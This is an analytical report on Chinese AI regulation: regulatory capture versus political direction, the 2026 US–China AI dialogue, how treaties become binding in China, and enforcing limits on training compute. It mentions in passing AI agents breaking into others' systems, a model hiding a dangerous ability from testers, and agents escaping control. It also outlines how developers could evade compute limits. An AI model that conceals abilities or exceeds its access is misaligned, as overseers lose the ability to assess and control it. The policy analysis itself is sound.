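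Technical limits don't explain the other changes as well, since a company can stop profiling its users and can pay a fine of 100,000 yuan. Limiting the security assessment to influential services saved small developers work, but also let the CAC concentrate on the services it cared about most. These changes look more like a choice to favour growth, though it isn't clear from them who persuaded whom.

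The timing suggests that political leaders influenced the choice. The Politburo called for attention to developing artificial general intelligence on 28 April 2023, while the draft was open for comment until 10 May. The CAC approved the final measures internally on 23 May. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, note that it published them in July, a day after Premier Li Qiang had encouraged the big technology companies. Li spoke seven weeks after the internal approval, so his remarks probably explain the timing of the announcement better than its contents, and the Politburo's statement is a more plausible influence on the text.

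### From draft to final rule in 2026

The December 2025 draft of the companion rules covered all human-like AI, while the final version of April 2026 covers only services that provide continuous emotional interaction. The draft required a person to take over the conversation when a user was in serious danger, for example from suicidal thoughts. The final version replaced this with a softer duty to intervene and alert a contact. The CAC and its partners also added "promotion" to the title of the chapter on services and included childcare among the uses they encourage.

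The rules for children became stricter between the draft and the final version. According to Concordia AI, the draft's single "minor mode" became several modes for different ages, and users under 14 now need a parent's consent. The stricter rules include the ban on virtual partners for minors, which also covers virtual family members. The final version prohibits content that could lead children to copy unsafe behaviour or develop extreme emotions.

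Concordia AI thinks the authorities removed requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale. That explanation is convincing for the human takeover requirement, since a popular service would need trained staff at all hours. But companies could run a crisis line with human staff, though it would be expensive, and the change saved them a good deal of money. Ordinary correction of the rules and industry influence may both have contributed.

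The rules for minors are harder to explain as a favour to industry, because they close off a market and require companies to build extra controls. They make more sense as a way for the regulator to protect itself from public anger, because parents can easily understand a story about a child and a virtual girlfriend and know which regulator to blame.

The 2026 rules also revived an idea that the CAC had dropped in 2023. The first draft of the generative AI rules would have required companies to protect all users from overreliance, but the final text protected only minors. The 2026 rules prohibit companion services from encouraging emotional dependence in adults as well. So the CAC can restore a duty it has weakened once the harm becomes visible in a product, though usually for a narrower group of companies.

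### The Ant Group listing and two kinds of pressure

The critic who opened the discussion of Chinese regulators in 2025 called capture the norm in China, citing the halted share sale of Ant Group in November 2020 as an example. The critic defined capture as serving either political or industry interests, which combines two different problems. Industry capture means that a regulator serves the companies it should control, while political direction means that its superiors decide what it does.

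Ant, the financial technology company founded by Jack Ma, was about to sell shares at a valuation of around $320 billion, higher than JPMorgan's. Presenting itself as a technology company helped it avoid some financial rules and, by Zhang's estimate, gave it four times the value of a comparable financial firm. Ma publicly criticised financial regulators in late October. On 2 November four of them published draft rules requiring online lenders to provide at least 30% of the money for loans they made jointly with banks. The Shanghai stock exchange suspended the listing the next day, two days before trading was due to begin.

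The Ant case is poor evidence that industry had captured the regulators, because Ant badly wanted the listing and lost it. Zhang believes that financial regulators were genuinely concerned about risks to the whole financial system and took the matter to the top leadership after Ma's speech. In her account, pressure from above added to a concern the regulators already had. The case is good evidence of political direction, especially since the crackdown then spread to companies that had nothing to do with lending.

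Before 2020, regulators let the big platforms expand with few checks, which looks more like regulatory capture. But Zhang attributes most of that leniency to the leadership's support for the sector. Companies may not need to capture a regulator if they can persuade its superiors, or if those superiors already want the same thing.

The evidence of industry influence is stronger elsewhere. The first draft of China's E-Commerce Law, released in 2017, had eight detailed provisions on protecting data. Most of these provisions disappeared from later versions after technology firms lobbied intensively. The conviction of Lu Wei, a former director of the CAC, is more direct evidence against the agency itself, because the court found that he had taken some of the money in return for favours in managing the internet. But his corruption was personal, and it doesn't prove that companies control the agency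 now.

Cases where companies and leaders want different things are the best way to tell regulatory capture from political direction. Graylin and colleagues report that foreign customers provide a growing share of Chinese AI developers' revenue, yet Beijing proposed limits on exporting advanced models. The companies also had commercial reasons to oppose the ban on virtual partners for minors. The state went ahead in both cases, although its export proposal still lets foreigners use the models online. Political direction therefore seems stronger than capture in AI, but the evidence is limited because leaders and companies agree about so much.

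### Local officials and favoured firms

Local leaders have their own reasons to be lenient with AI companies. Graylin and colleagues found that the state consistently assesses regional leaders on job creation, growth in business and the tax base, innovation, and social stability. An AI company can help with the first three. In return, local governments offer offices, some computing power and, often most valuable, access to city and provincial leaders. They also seek shares in start-ups, which gives them a financial reason to protect the companies.

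Many local rules on AI reflect these priorities. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed AI regulations in 2022 that required assessments of high-risk systems but didn't explain how to classify them. Zhang concludes that such provisions are often just formalities. By 2024 at least 17 city governments had reportedly promised vouchers to help AI start-ups pay for computing power.

China's fight against air pollution shows how far local governments can go to protect industry. In 2013 the State Council ordered the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei region to cut fine-particle pollution by 25% by 2017. Local governments depended on the steelworks and power plants that produced much of it. According to the critic, officials in Hebei and Shandong underreported emissions, disabled monitors and delayed enforcement. In Xi'an, environmental officials stuffed gauze into monitoring equipment to lower the readings, and a court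 sentenced seven people in 2017.

In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), the economists Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu found that reported levels of larger particles rose by 35% as soon as automatic monitors replaced manual reporting. Earlier reports had evidently hidden much of the pollution, since the air had not suddenly become dirtier.

The central government responded by bypassing local officials. It piloted a central inspection team in Hebei at the turn of 2016 and had inspected all 31 mainland provinces by the end of 2017. By the official count, the inspections led to penalties for about 29,000 companies and disciplinary action against more than 18,000 officials. The environment ministry also sent 5,600 inspectors to 28 northern cities in 2017. Beijing's average fine-particle level fell from about 90 micrograms per cubic metre in 2013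 to 58 in 2017, though favourable weather contributed to the drop at the end of that period.

The inspections also did harm. In the winter of 2017, some northern towns banned coal heating before homes had a gas supply, and the ministry had to let people burn coal again. This is close to the overreaction Zhang describes.

There is no comparable public evidence for AI, such as a known case of a local government falsifying a model's safety test or hiding a training run for a favoured company. Provincial assessments vary in rigour, which may reflect protection of local companies but could equally reflect differences in staff and skill. Shanghai has a large AI industry to protect, yet it reported most of the removals in one phase of the CAC's 2025 campaign.

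Local leaders also have less reason to resist content rules than pollution rules. Cleaning the air meant closing factories, whereas content rules cost an AI company relatively little and help local leaders maintain social stability. The central CAC tests each filed model itself, so a province cannot easily get a bad chatbot approved by hiding its faults. The pollution case would be a closer guide if Beijing ordered a limit on training, because that could threaten the growth of a city's most valued company. Even then, inspectors would have far fewer sites to visit than they did when looking for polluting factories and boilers.

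### When strictness pays

Strict control of AI can also suit China's leaders, who fear disorder and have already accepted commercial losses to prevent it. By February 2023 the authorities had told Tencent and Ant not to offer ChatGPT through their platforms. Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store shortly before the generative AI measures took effect. In May 2025 the government, in its first white paper on national security, listed AI among the technologies that bring both benefits and dangers, and called for systems to supervise and evaluate its safety.

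Fear of blame can also make lower officials strict. An official who approves a model that later causes a disaster may face punishment, while the benefits of approving a safe model go mostly to the company and the city. Once the leadership has clearly ordered strict control, refusing approval becomes the safer choice for the official.

China's response to Covid-19 shows how much local officials' behaviour can depend on which failures Beijing will punish. Zhang describes a lax start, severe lockdowns and then a sudden end to the restrictions. During the lockdowns, local leaders closed businesses and kept workers at home despite the damage to growth, because an outbreak could end their careers. The same kind of officials who had protected polluting factories were willing to stop much of their local economy.

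China's leadership has not yet made excessive caution about AI the safer choice for regulators. Zhang Linghan, the law professor who helped draft the CAC's testing standard, wrote in 2023 that failing to develop AI was the greatest insecurity. Developers at the 2026 Shanghai conference generally treated safety as compliance with government rules and mostly did not prioritize loss of control. Some blamed American chip restrictions, arguing that laboratories short of computing power are more likely to cut corners on testing. That argument also serves their interest in getting more chips.

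A serious accident would probably change these incentives within days, as the leadership looked for people to blame and regulators tried to prove their loyalty. Angela Zhang warns that intervention can come only after the damage has become difficult or very costly to reverse.

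## Who negotiates AI agreements for China and makes them binding at home?

China's leadership chooses a negotiator for each set of AI talks. In 2026 it gave the most important talks, those with the United States, to Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also leads on trade. Neither the CAC nor MOST leads them. Anything his team agrees to would still need the backing of a Chinese law, regulation or departmental rule before officials could punish a company for ignoring it.

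### Who has spoken for China

| Occasion | Main Chinese representative | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | MOST | Joint declaration on AI risks, not binding |
| Talks with the United States, Geneva, May 2024 | Foreign ministry | Exchange of views |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, with MOST taking part | Joint statement, not binding |
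| Talks with Britain, 2025 | Foreign ministry | Exchange of views |
| Talks with the United States, New York, September 2026 | Vice Premier He Lifeng, through the trade channel | Standing dialogue and incident channel, announced days later |

The choice often depends on whom the other side sends. Britain's science and technology department organised the Bletchley summit, and China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) was its natural counterpart. In Geneva the Americans came from the White House and the State Department, so a foreign ministry official, Yang Tao, led the Chinese delegation. In 2026 the United States put its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in charge. A senior American official explained that Bessent and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, already handled most business with China, according to Guancha's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能"共同风险"* (2026), a Chinese account of an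 Axios report. He Lifeng was already Bessent's counterpart in the trade talks.

A ministry's place in a delegation is weak evidence of its power over AI companies. The Ministry of Science and Technology attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in the same year that it lost many of its functions at home. The foreign ministry can speak for China on AI, but it has no inspectors and writes none of the rules that developers follow.

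### The agreement of September 2026

China announced the AI dialogue in May 2026. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* noted that China and the US had not formally discussed AI risks since Geneva, and that the agenda and participants were unclear. Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals. He expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start.

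He Lifeng met Bessent and Greer in New York on 20 September for trade talks that also covered AI (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). The Americans proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents and kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. But Bessent told CNBC that he and He Lifeng had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency hotline, and he wanted a shared understanding of the main risks, including AI agents that escape control (Hong Kong Economic Journal, *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*).

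On 24 September, the spokesman for China's commerce ministry named He Lifeng and Bessent as the two leads and called their meeting the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the ministry expected follow-up work to stay in that mechanism. In effect, the 2026 talks started a new series rather than resuming the one the foreign ministry had led in Geneva.

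Xi's state visit to Washington ended the next day, and on 26 September China confirmed the result. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Xinhua's text keeps the ordinary term. The wording could affect the scope of the talks, because "super intelligence" points to the most advanced systems, while a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits could cover almost anything.

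### Did the November round take place?

No public account confirms that the United States and China have set up a direct channel for AI alerts. On 10 November Bessent told a dinner in New York that the two sides would meet in Shenzhen, where the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum were about to gather. They would share methods for testing models and create the channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商"超级智能"* (2026) also describes the channel as something the Americans hoped to build with China, so it evidently did not exist yet.

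Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control. It mentions neither a round of the dialogue nor the incident channel. Michelle Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that on the same day the commerce ministry announced that a new US–China Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November. The ministry was willing to publicise progress on trade, so its silence on AI is a little more significant.

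Five days later, Gilad Abiri's opinion article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round as scheduled for November. Officials may have discussed AI in Shenzhen without announcing it, so the round could have taken place, been postponed or been reduced to a brief exchange between the leaders. Xi and Trump expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

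The make-up of the Chinese team is almost as unclear. He Lifeng's name is public, but neither government has published a list of the ministries on his team. The two governments disclosed more about earlier talks. When they set up a dialogue on cybercrime in 2015, the White House listed the Chinese participants as the ministries of public security, state security and justice, and the internet office (the CAC's state name at the time). China's account of the Geneva talks also listed the agencies that attended.

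Neither side has said which Chinese agency will run the incident channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the public statements do not cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The commerce ministry already manages the follow-up to the talks, and the foreign ministry has the most experience passing urgent messages to other governments.

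But the CAC would probably get the information first. Under rules that took effect in November 2025, most network operators must report a significant cybersecurity incident to their provincial cyberspace office within four hours. Companies that discover a flaw in their own software report it to MIIT within two days. If an intruder used an AI agent to break into a Shanghai company's servers, Shanghai's cyberspace office would pass the report to the central CAC, where someone would have to decide whether to tell the officials in charge of the channel.

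These domestic rules fit AI incidents badly because they deal with damage to networks, data and services. They less clearly require a developer to report that its own agent has broken into someone else's system, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. A model that hid a dangerous ability from its testers would not have caused a cybersecurity incident. China would need to require developers to report such cases before it could reliably warn the United States about them.

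### From a signature to a duty on a company

The legislature's 1990 law on concluding treaties lets China make agreements in three names.

| In whose name | Who decides to negotiate and sign |
|---|---|
| The People's Republic of China | The State Council, on a proposal from the foreign ministry or from another department together with it |
| The Chinese government | The State Council in most cases |
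| A single department | The department itself, if the matter lies within its powers; the State Council if the matter is important or touches other departments' powers |

Some agreements need approval at home after they are signed. The legislature's Standing Committee must decide whether to ratify an agreement if it is a political treaty, changes a border, deals with extradition, contradicts a Chinese law, or if its terms require ratification. The State Council can approve many of the others. Under the treaty regulations the State Council issued in 2022, the department that proposes an agreement should consult the other departments affected and resolve conflicts with Chinese law.

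Suppose China and the United States agree that their developers must report serious AI incidents within 24 hours and that the two governments will share the reports. China's commerce ministry could not conclude the agreement alone, because the duty would fall on companies that the CAC, MIIT and the police supervise. It would consult those agencies before sending the draft to the State Council. Vice Premier He Lifeng would need formal written authority to sign for the government, because the treaty law exempts the premier and the foreign minister from that requirement but not a vice premier.

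Whether the legislature has to approve the agreement would depend on its content. A simple duty to notify probably contradicts no Chinese law, so the State Council could approve the agreement without the legislature, unless the text itself required ratification. That could change if American officials also wanted companies' records, because the Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. An agreement that overrode this rule would have to go to the legislature's Standing Committee.

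Once in force, an AI agreement with the United States would bind the Chinese state, but it would not by itself require a developer in Hangzhou to report to anyone. China's constitution has no provision that makes treaties domestic law automatically or sets their rank relative to other laws. Courts apply some treaties directly, mostly in commercial and maritime disputes, because particular statutes require it. The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 commits the state to carry out its treaties in good faith and to take suitable measures to do so, but it leaves those measures to other legislation. To fine the Hangzhou developer, a regulator would need a domestic rule that sets out the duty, the penalty and the enforcing body.

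The quickest route would be a joint departmental rule from the CAC, MIIT and the police ministry. Because the Legislation Law does not list treaties among the grounds for such a rule, the State Council would probably have to issue a decision along with its approval. The penalties would also be weak, and a large developer might choose to pay the fine rather than file an embarrassing report. State Council guidance limits the fines that a departmental rule can create to 100,000 yuan in most cases, and to 200,000 yuan where a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. The CAC's companion measures use the same amounts.

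A State Council regulation could set much higher fines and name the department in charge. If it only told each department to act within its existing duties, as the generative AI measures do, a developer could report to MIIT while the CAC was expecting the report. China avoided this problem with chemical weapons by legislating early. The State Council issued its regulation on controlled chemicals in December 1995, more than a year before China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, and put the chemical industry authority in charge.

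China has not begun to make the September 2026 agreement binding at home. The two governments announced it in separate statements and have published no treaty text, and Xinhua calls it a "consensus". It appears to be a political commitment between the two leaderships that places no duties on companies in either country.

A political commitment can still change Chinese law. In December 2018 Xi promised Trump in Buenos Aires that China would control fentanyl drugs as a whole class. Four months later the police ministry, the health commission and the drug regulator announced the change, and it took effect on 1 May 2019. China had no treaty to ratify, and the agencies that acted were not the ones that negotiated on trade. But they only had to add an entry to a list of controlled drugs that inspectors, police and courts already enforced. Traffickers then moved to ingredients that the new entry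 did not cover.

The catalogue of restricted exports is the closest thing to such a list for AI. If Xi promised to stop certain models from leaving the country, the commerce ministry and MOST could act within months. A promise about training or internal use would take longer to carry out, because no existing list or permit covers either.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, and China offered to host its headquarters there. It had 38 founding members by November 2026. China has presented it as a place to share technology, help developing countries develop their own AI, and bring national strategies and technical standards closer.

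An organisation of this kind can bind its members to its founding agreement, which usually covers voting, contributions and a secretariat, without binding them to limits on AI. China's original proposal stressed respect for differences between national policies and did not include a power to inspect developers or penalise governments. Based on what China has said publicly, a member could participate fully and still leave its own AI companies unregulated.

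The organisation might influence Chinese developers through standards. If its members endorsed a method for testing whether a model can help with hacking, TC260 could add it to the standard used in the CAC's filing procedure, though Chinese regulators would be free to leave it out.

The United States is unlikely to help turn the organisation into a global regulator. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted by Concordia AI, supports exchanging incident reports and testing methods, but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. Cai also opposes leaving AI governance to a closed club of a few powers. An organisation with dozens of members addresses that concern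 better than the dialogue with Washington does.

### Can the negotiators deliver?

Separating negotiators from enforcers creates a risk that China won't carry out what it agrees to. He Lifeng outranks every minister, but he does not sit on the Politburo Standing Committee, and the CAC reports within the party to Cai Qi, who does. He Lifeng therefore cannot simply order the CAC to rewrite its tests. The commerce ministry is in an even weaker position, since it has the same rank as the CAC and MIIT. Negotiators who do not run the enforcing agency may also promise something it can't do. A trade team could agree to exchange test results on loss of control before anyone had asked whether the CAC has any.

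Another difficulty with placing AI in the trade channel is that He Lifeng and Bessent also negotiate tariffs, farm goods and rare earths, so either side could hold up an AI commitment to gain something on those issues. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Michelle Ng that both governments may want to start with easier subjects, such as agriculture, to show results and build trust. If they do, the AI talks could be delayed for a long time.

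How much the separation matters depends on the subject. Bessent's original aim was to keep powerful models from spreading to dangerous groups. The trade channel suits that aim on the Chinese side because the commerce ministry runs export licensing and could enforce much of what it agreed to. He Lifeng's ties to the NDRC, which he headed until 2023, should also help. The separation is a much bigger problem for runaway agents and unsafe releases, where the negotiators would depend on the CAC and MIIT for both information and enforcement.

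The United States has the same problem, since its AI testing centre, CAISI, is outside Bessent's department.

A strong counterargument is that Chinese ministries do not negotiate on their own authority. He Lifeng needs a mandate from the leadership before he can agree to anything important, and once the leadership has decided, the party commissions can tell every agency to carry out its part. The science commission has already made several ministries change their rules on research projects. The fentanyl decision suggests that a promise from Xi can get agencies to act even if they took no part in the talks. A foreign government might prefer a negotiator with political weight to a technical regulator who would have to ask permission for each sentence. China took the same view in 2015, when it kept the head of the CAC out of the talks on hacking.

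The reply is convincing for a single decision that Xi clearly wants, but less so for an incident channel, which has to work at short notice and for years. Officials at a provincial cyberspace office would have to recognise a serious AI incident, report it upwards even if it might embarrass a local company, and trust that headquarters wanted a foreign government to know. A commission can order officials to start this routine, but the order cannot give them the judgement they need or remove their fear of blame.

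The party's structure also makes coordination difficult. A disagreement between Cai Qi, Ding Xuexiang and He Lifeng would have to go to Xi or the Standing Committee, which can settle only a limited number of disputes about AI. If the leadership intends the channel to work, the first public sign may be a routine measure, such as a Chinese rule specifying which incidents developers must report and which office they must call.

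## Could the two bodies enforce an international limit on AI training?

Neither the CAC nor MOST could enforce an international limit on AI training with its present powers. If the Chinese leadership wanted such a limit, it could probably find and stop a large training run in China, but it would rely mostly on the planning commission, the power companies and the police. Foreign governments would also want proof that the run had stopped, and no Chinese agency is responsible for providing it.

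### What a demanding treaty would ask

*A Narrow Path*, the proposal that the critic tested against Chinese politics in 2025, is a plan for avoiding human extinction from AI. It begins with national laws and institutions meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, for 20 years. International institutions would then keep rivalry between governments from undoing those measures, while scientists worked out how to build powerful AI that people can control.

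ControlAI, the campaign group behind the plan, describes the national regulator's work in a separate brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. The regulator would issue three kinds of licence, with thresholds measured in FLOP, the basic arithmetic operations that chips perform during training.

| Licence | Who would need it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers planning a run above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | A detailed plan for reducing risks, including how to shut the system down |
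| Compute | Cloud companies and data centres operating above 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second | Tracking of hardware and identity checks on customers |
| Application | Developers building on a licensed model | Continued compliance, with automatic approval if the model gains no significant ability |

Developers would be banned from building models of any size that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape their assigned environment or improve other AI systems. They would also need a safety case, a solid argument that the system won't use any dangerous abilities it has. The regulator could withdraw licences, delete models and bring criminal cases against offenders. *A Narrow Path* also proposes letting it dissolve a company and auction its assets, and making it independent enough of politicians to use these powers.

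The compute licence is stricter than it looks, because a leading AI chip can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and a room with about a hundred of them would reach the threshold. Running continuously, that room would take more than three years to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A developer that used only unlicensed rooms would need about a dozen of them to finish such a run in 100 days at perfect efficiency, and closer to 30 in practice. This makes it hard to hide a large run by splitting it among unlicensed rooms, but the regulator would have to license many sites, including university laboratories.

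Other proposals depend less on a national regulator. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such plans, recommends a treaty that sets a compute threshold and has auditors check models, information security and company governance under international oversight. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead an agreement that limits training and tracks chips and their use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes a system modeled on nuclear inspections and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The agency would have to decide whether the CAC, or whichever body China chose, regulated well enough.

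### Four objections

The critic first objects that China cannot supply an independent regulator. In the critic's scenario, China signs in good faith, but a laboratory and its local allies then press for small favours, such as an under-reported training run or a deliberately weak test. Eventually the laboratory nears superintelligence, and the regulator either hasn't noticed or is complicit.

The DiDi case partly answers this objection, because it showed that the CAC can overpower a company when the leadership agrees. The leadership would have to agree before China could sign a treaty. But in the critic's scenario, no leader decides to break the treaty. The CAC's secrecy would let it make small concessions for years, and bad news reaches Chinese leaders late. The objection is therefore strongest for routine enforcement, where someone outside the chain of command needs to be able to notice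 what the regulator has missed.

The critic also worries that a laboratory might become a "regional champion" whose patrons in local government adjust its safety assessments and delay inspections. The critic mentions iFlytek in Anhui province and the cloud centres in Guizhou as businesses with strong backing in less developed regions. Local officials did protect polluting factories in this way, but they would have less control over the evidence of a large training run. The chips come from a few suppliers, most of them outside the province, and the electricity usually comes from grid companies that the central government owns. A province could manage an inspector's visit more easily than it could alter those companies' records. Hiding a training run would be easier if the data centre generated its own power.

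The critic suggests giving local officials equipment and training, which would help them and let outsiders see more. Another suggestion is to give the party a more direct role in oversight, but the critic is unsure about this because it would strengthen the party and move further from the usual idea of an independent regulator.

Companies might also evade the limit without official help. The critic imagines a laboratory that trains several models below the threshold on local and grey-market chips, then merges them into a much more capable system. Merging may not match the results of one large run, but a company can also continue training an existing model, or train a new one on an older model's answers, in stages that each stay below the limit. The treaty could count all the computing behind a model, including the models it came from, but inspectors would need the company's records to calculate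 the total.

According to the critic, Chinese laboratories would be more willing than others to take such risks, because competition is fierce, profit margins are low and liability is weak. The critic cites the shopping company Pinduoduo, whose app exploited flaws in Android phones to collect excessive data and interfere with rival apps. Independent researchers exposed the problem, and Google suspended the app from its store in March 2023. This example doesn't establish that Chinese companies cheat more than Western ones. Volkswagen deceived American and European regulators about its diesel cars for years, and outside researchers helped expose that too.

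A proposal that the researcher Yonadav Shavit published in 2023 would give inspectors a way to check a company's account of its training:

1. Chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model's weights during training.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, including its data and settings.
3. Inspectors collect fingerprints from a sample of chips and ask the developer which run produced them.
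4. They repeat small parts of the training to see whether the transcript is accurate.

A company that had used ten times the computing it declared would struggle to explain the extra fingerprints. But the method works only if chipmakers build the recording function into their chips, data centres leave it on and officials check enough chips. In China, companies such as Huawei and the chip manufacturer SMIC would have to cooperate. The critic adds that the party committees inside technology companies could help enforce the rules. The committees are close enough to hear of a secret project early, but they answer to the same leadership as the CAC and have no known expertise in auditing a training run.

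The critic expects defection by the Chinese state to be the biggest obstacle. As China's own industry improves, it needs foreign chips and markets less, so it would lose less by breaking the treaty. The critic points out that North Korea stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty until it could develop nuclear weapons, that the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when missile defence became a higher priority, and that Russia left the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. The American and Russian governments at least gave formal notice, but a secret training programme would give the other side no time to respond.

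No regulator could stop its own government from secretly breaking the limit. The CAC works for the leaders who would decide to break it, and it has no authority over the armed forces, which might run the project. An American regulator with full legal independence would have little more chance of stopping a classified programme that the president had approved.

Whether leaders would break the limit would depend heavily on whether they thought superintelligence could be controlled. If they thought nobody could control it, a secret project would endanger them as well as their rivals, and each government would mainly need reassurance about the other. If they thought they could control it, they might see winning the race as worth the risk and expect the other side to cheat. Xi's remarks about keeping AI under human control don't make clear which he believes. The critic would also punish cheating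 with sanctions and reward compliance with advanced chips, market access and a share of the benefits from safe AI.

### A training run above the limit

Suppose China has accepted a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations but hasn't yet given any agency new powers. A developer plans a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a new data centre in Guizhou. If each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and the run uses 40% of that capacity, the developer needs about 29,000 chips for 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, the site would draw about 40 megawatts.

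Officials who deal with buildings and power would be the first to know about a data centre of this size, because it needs an energy review from the planning commission's local branches and a connection from the grid company. Customs would have records of legally imported chips, and Chinese suppliers of those they had sold. Smuggled chips would be missing from both sets of records but would still use electricity. MIIT would know of the site if its operator rented computing to other companies, which requires a telecommunications licence. Under the published AI rules, none of these agencies or companies has to tell the CAC or MOST about a planned training run.

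Electricity use would show that a site was doing a lot of computing, but not whether it was training a model, because the same chips could be answering millions of chatbot users. A large training run tends to draw steady power for weeks, while demand from users rises and falls during the day, so an engineer might correctly guess which was happening. The company could obscure the pattern by doing both at the same site.

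MOST might learn of the training run in advance through its ethics platform, if the developer's own committee classed the project as high-risk. The CAC would normally learn of the model only when the developer filed it, after training had ended.

The police could enter most easily, because rules in force since 2018 let them inspect data centres and their machine rooms for cybersecurity. The CAC could inspect the handling of personal data, and MOST's investigators could enter and seal the premises if they could show that the case fell within their jurisdiction. Any of them would then need someone who could work out from the training records how many operations the run had used. CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory are more likely than the regulators to have such people, but neither has the power to enter.

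No agency has express authority to stop a training run because of its size, so the CAC would have to stretch data law, and MOST would have to stretch the law on scientific progress. A party commission could probably act faster by instructing the province, which could have the electricity cut off. But developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so the developer could take the latest copy to another site and continue, and nobody is currently responsible for checking for that.

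Any report to a foreign government would probably go through the commerce or foreign ministry.

| Step | CAC | MOST | Another body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know of the chips and electricity | No | No | NDRC, grid company, customs, sometimes MIIT |
| Know that the site will train a large model | Usually only after training | Possibly, through the ethics platform | The province or MIIT, if the developer seeks expert review |
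| Enter the data centre | For data inspections | If it has jurisdiction | Police |
| Count the operations used | No known capacity | No known capacity | Possibly CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory, without power to enter |
| Order a halt | Only by stretching data law | Only by stretching science law | Province, on orders from the party |
| Check that training hasn't resumed elsewhere | No | No | None |
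| Report abroad | Could supply information | No | Commerce or foreign ministry, not yet assigned |

The CAC is strongest when a company launches a product, and MOST when researchers propose a project. A limit on training would apply between these two stages. The State Council could close much of this gap with a regulation that made chip suppliers, grid companies and the NDRC report large computing sites to one office. The regulation would also give that office inspectors and the power to order a halt. The State Council could give this role to the CAC, but the NDRC or MIIT would start with more of the necessary information.

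### Nuclear inspections in a nuclear-armed state

The critic sees China's civil nuclear industry as a possible model for AI. The China Atomic Energy Authority, under MIIT, deals with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and oversees the control of nuclear material. The National Nuclear Safety Administration, part of the environment ministry, licenses reactors and inspects their safety. IAEA inspectors have the narrower task of checking a plant's records of its nuclear material against their own measurements and monitoring the material between visits with seals and cameras.

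Both Chinese nuclear agencies belong to ministries under party leadership, so neither is independent in the sense used in *A Narrow Path*. The critic still considers the arrangement a success because it combines competent regulators with some transparency and outside checks. It also separates reactor safety from checks for secret weapons work. An AI treaty might need a similar division, with one body judging whether a model is dangerous and another measuring the computing used to train it.

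But the analogy has a serious limit, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises China as a nuclear-weapon state. Under a voluntary offer, China lists the civilian facilities it is willing to open to IAEA safeguards, and the IAEA chooses among them. The IAEA concluded that in 2024 nuclear material "in selected facilities" in China and the four other recognised nuclear-weapon states had remained in peaceful use (reproduced in Energy Jobline, 2025). These safeguards don't restrict China's weapons programme, and inspectors don't search the country for undeclared sites.

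A limit on AI training would have to restrict the leading powers themselves, including at sites they hadn't declared. Inspectors would also have less physical evidence than nuclear inspectors, who can find traces of enriched uranium on a surface long after the work has stopped. A company can wipe its training logs and carry the finished model away on a few disks.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent in that China has the same duties as other members and international inspectors routinely visit its chemical plants. But it required China to give up weapons of doubtful military value, whereas a training limit would restrict a technology that China's leaders consider vital to the economy.

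### The return of a banned gas

The case of CFC-11 is a better test because companies in China broke a binding limit and outsiders caught them. Manufacturers once used this gas mainly to make insulating foam. It destroys ozone, so a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, required production to end worldwide by 2010.

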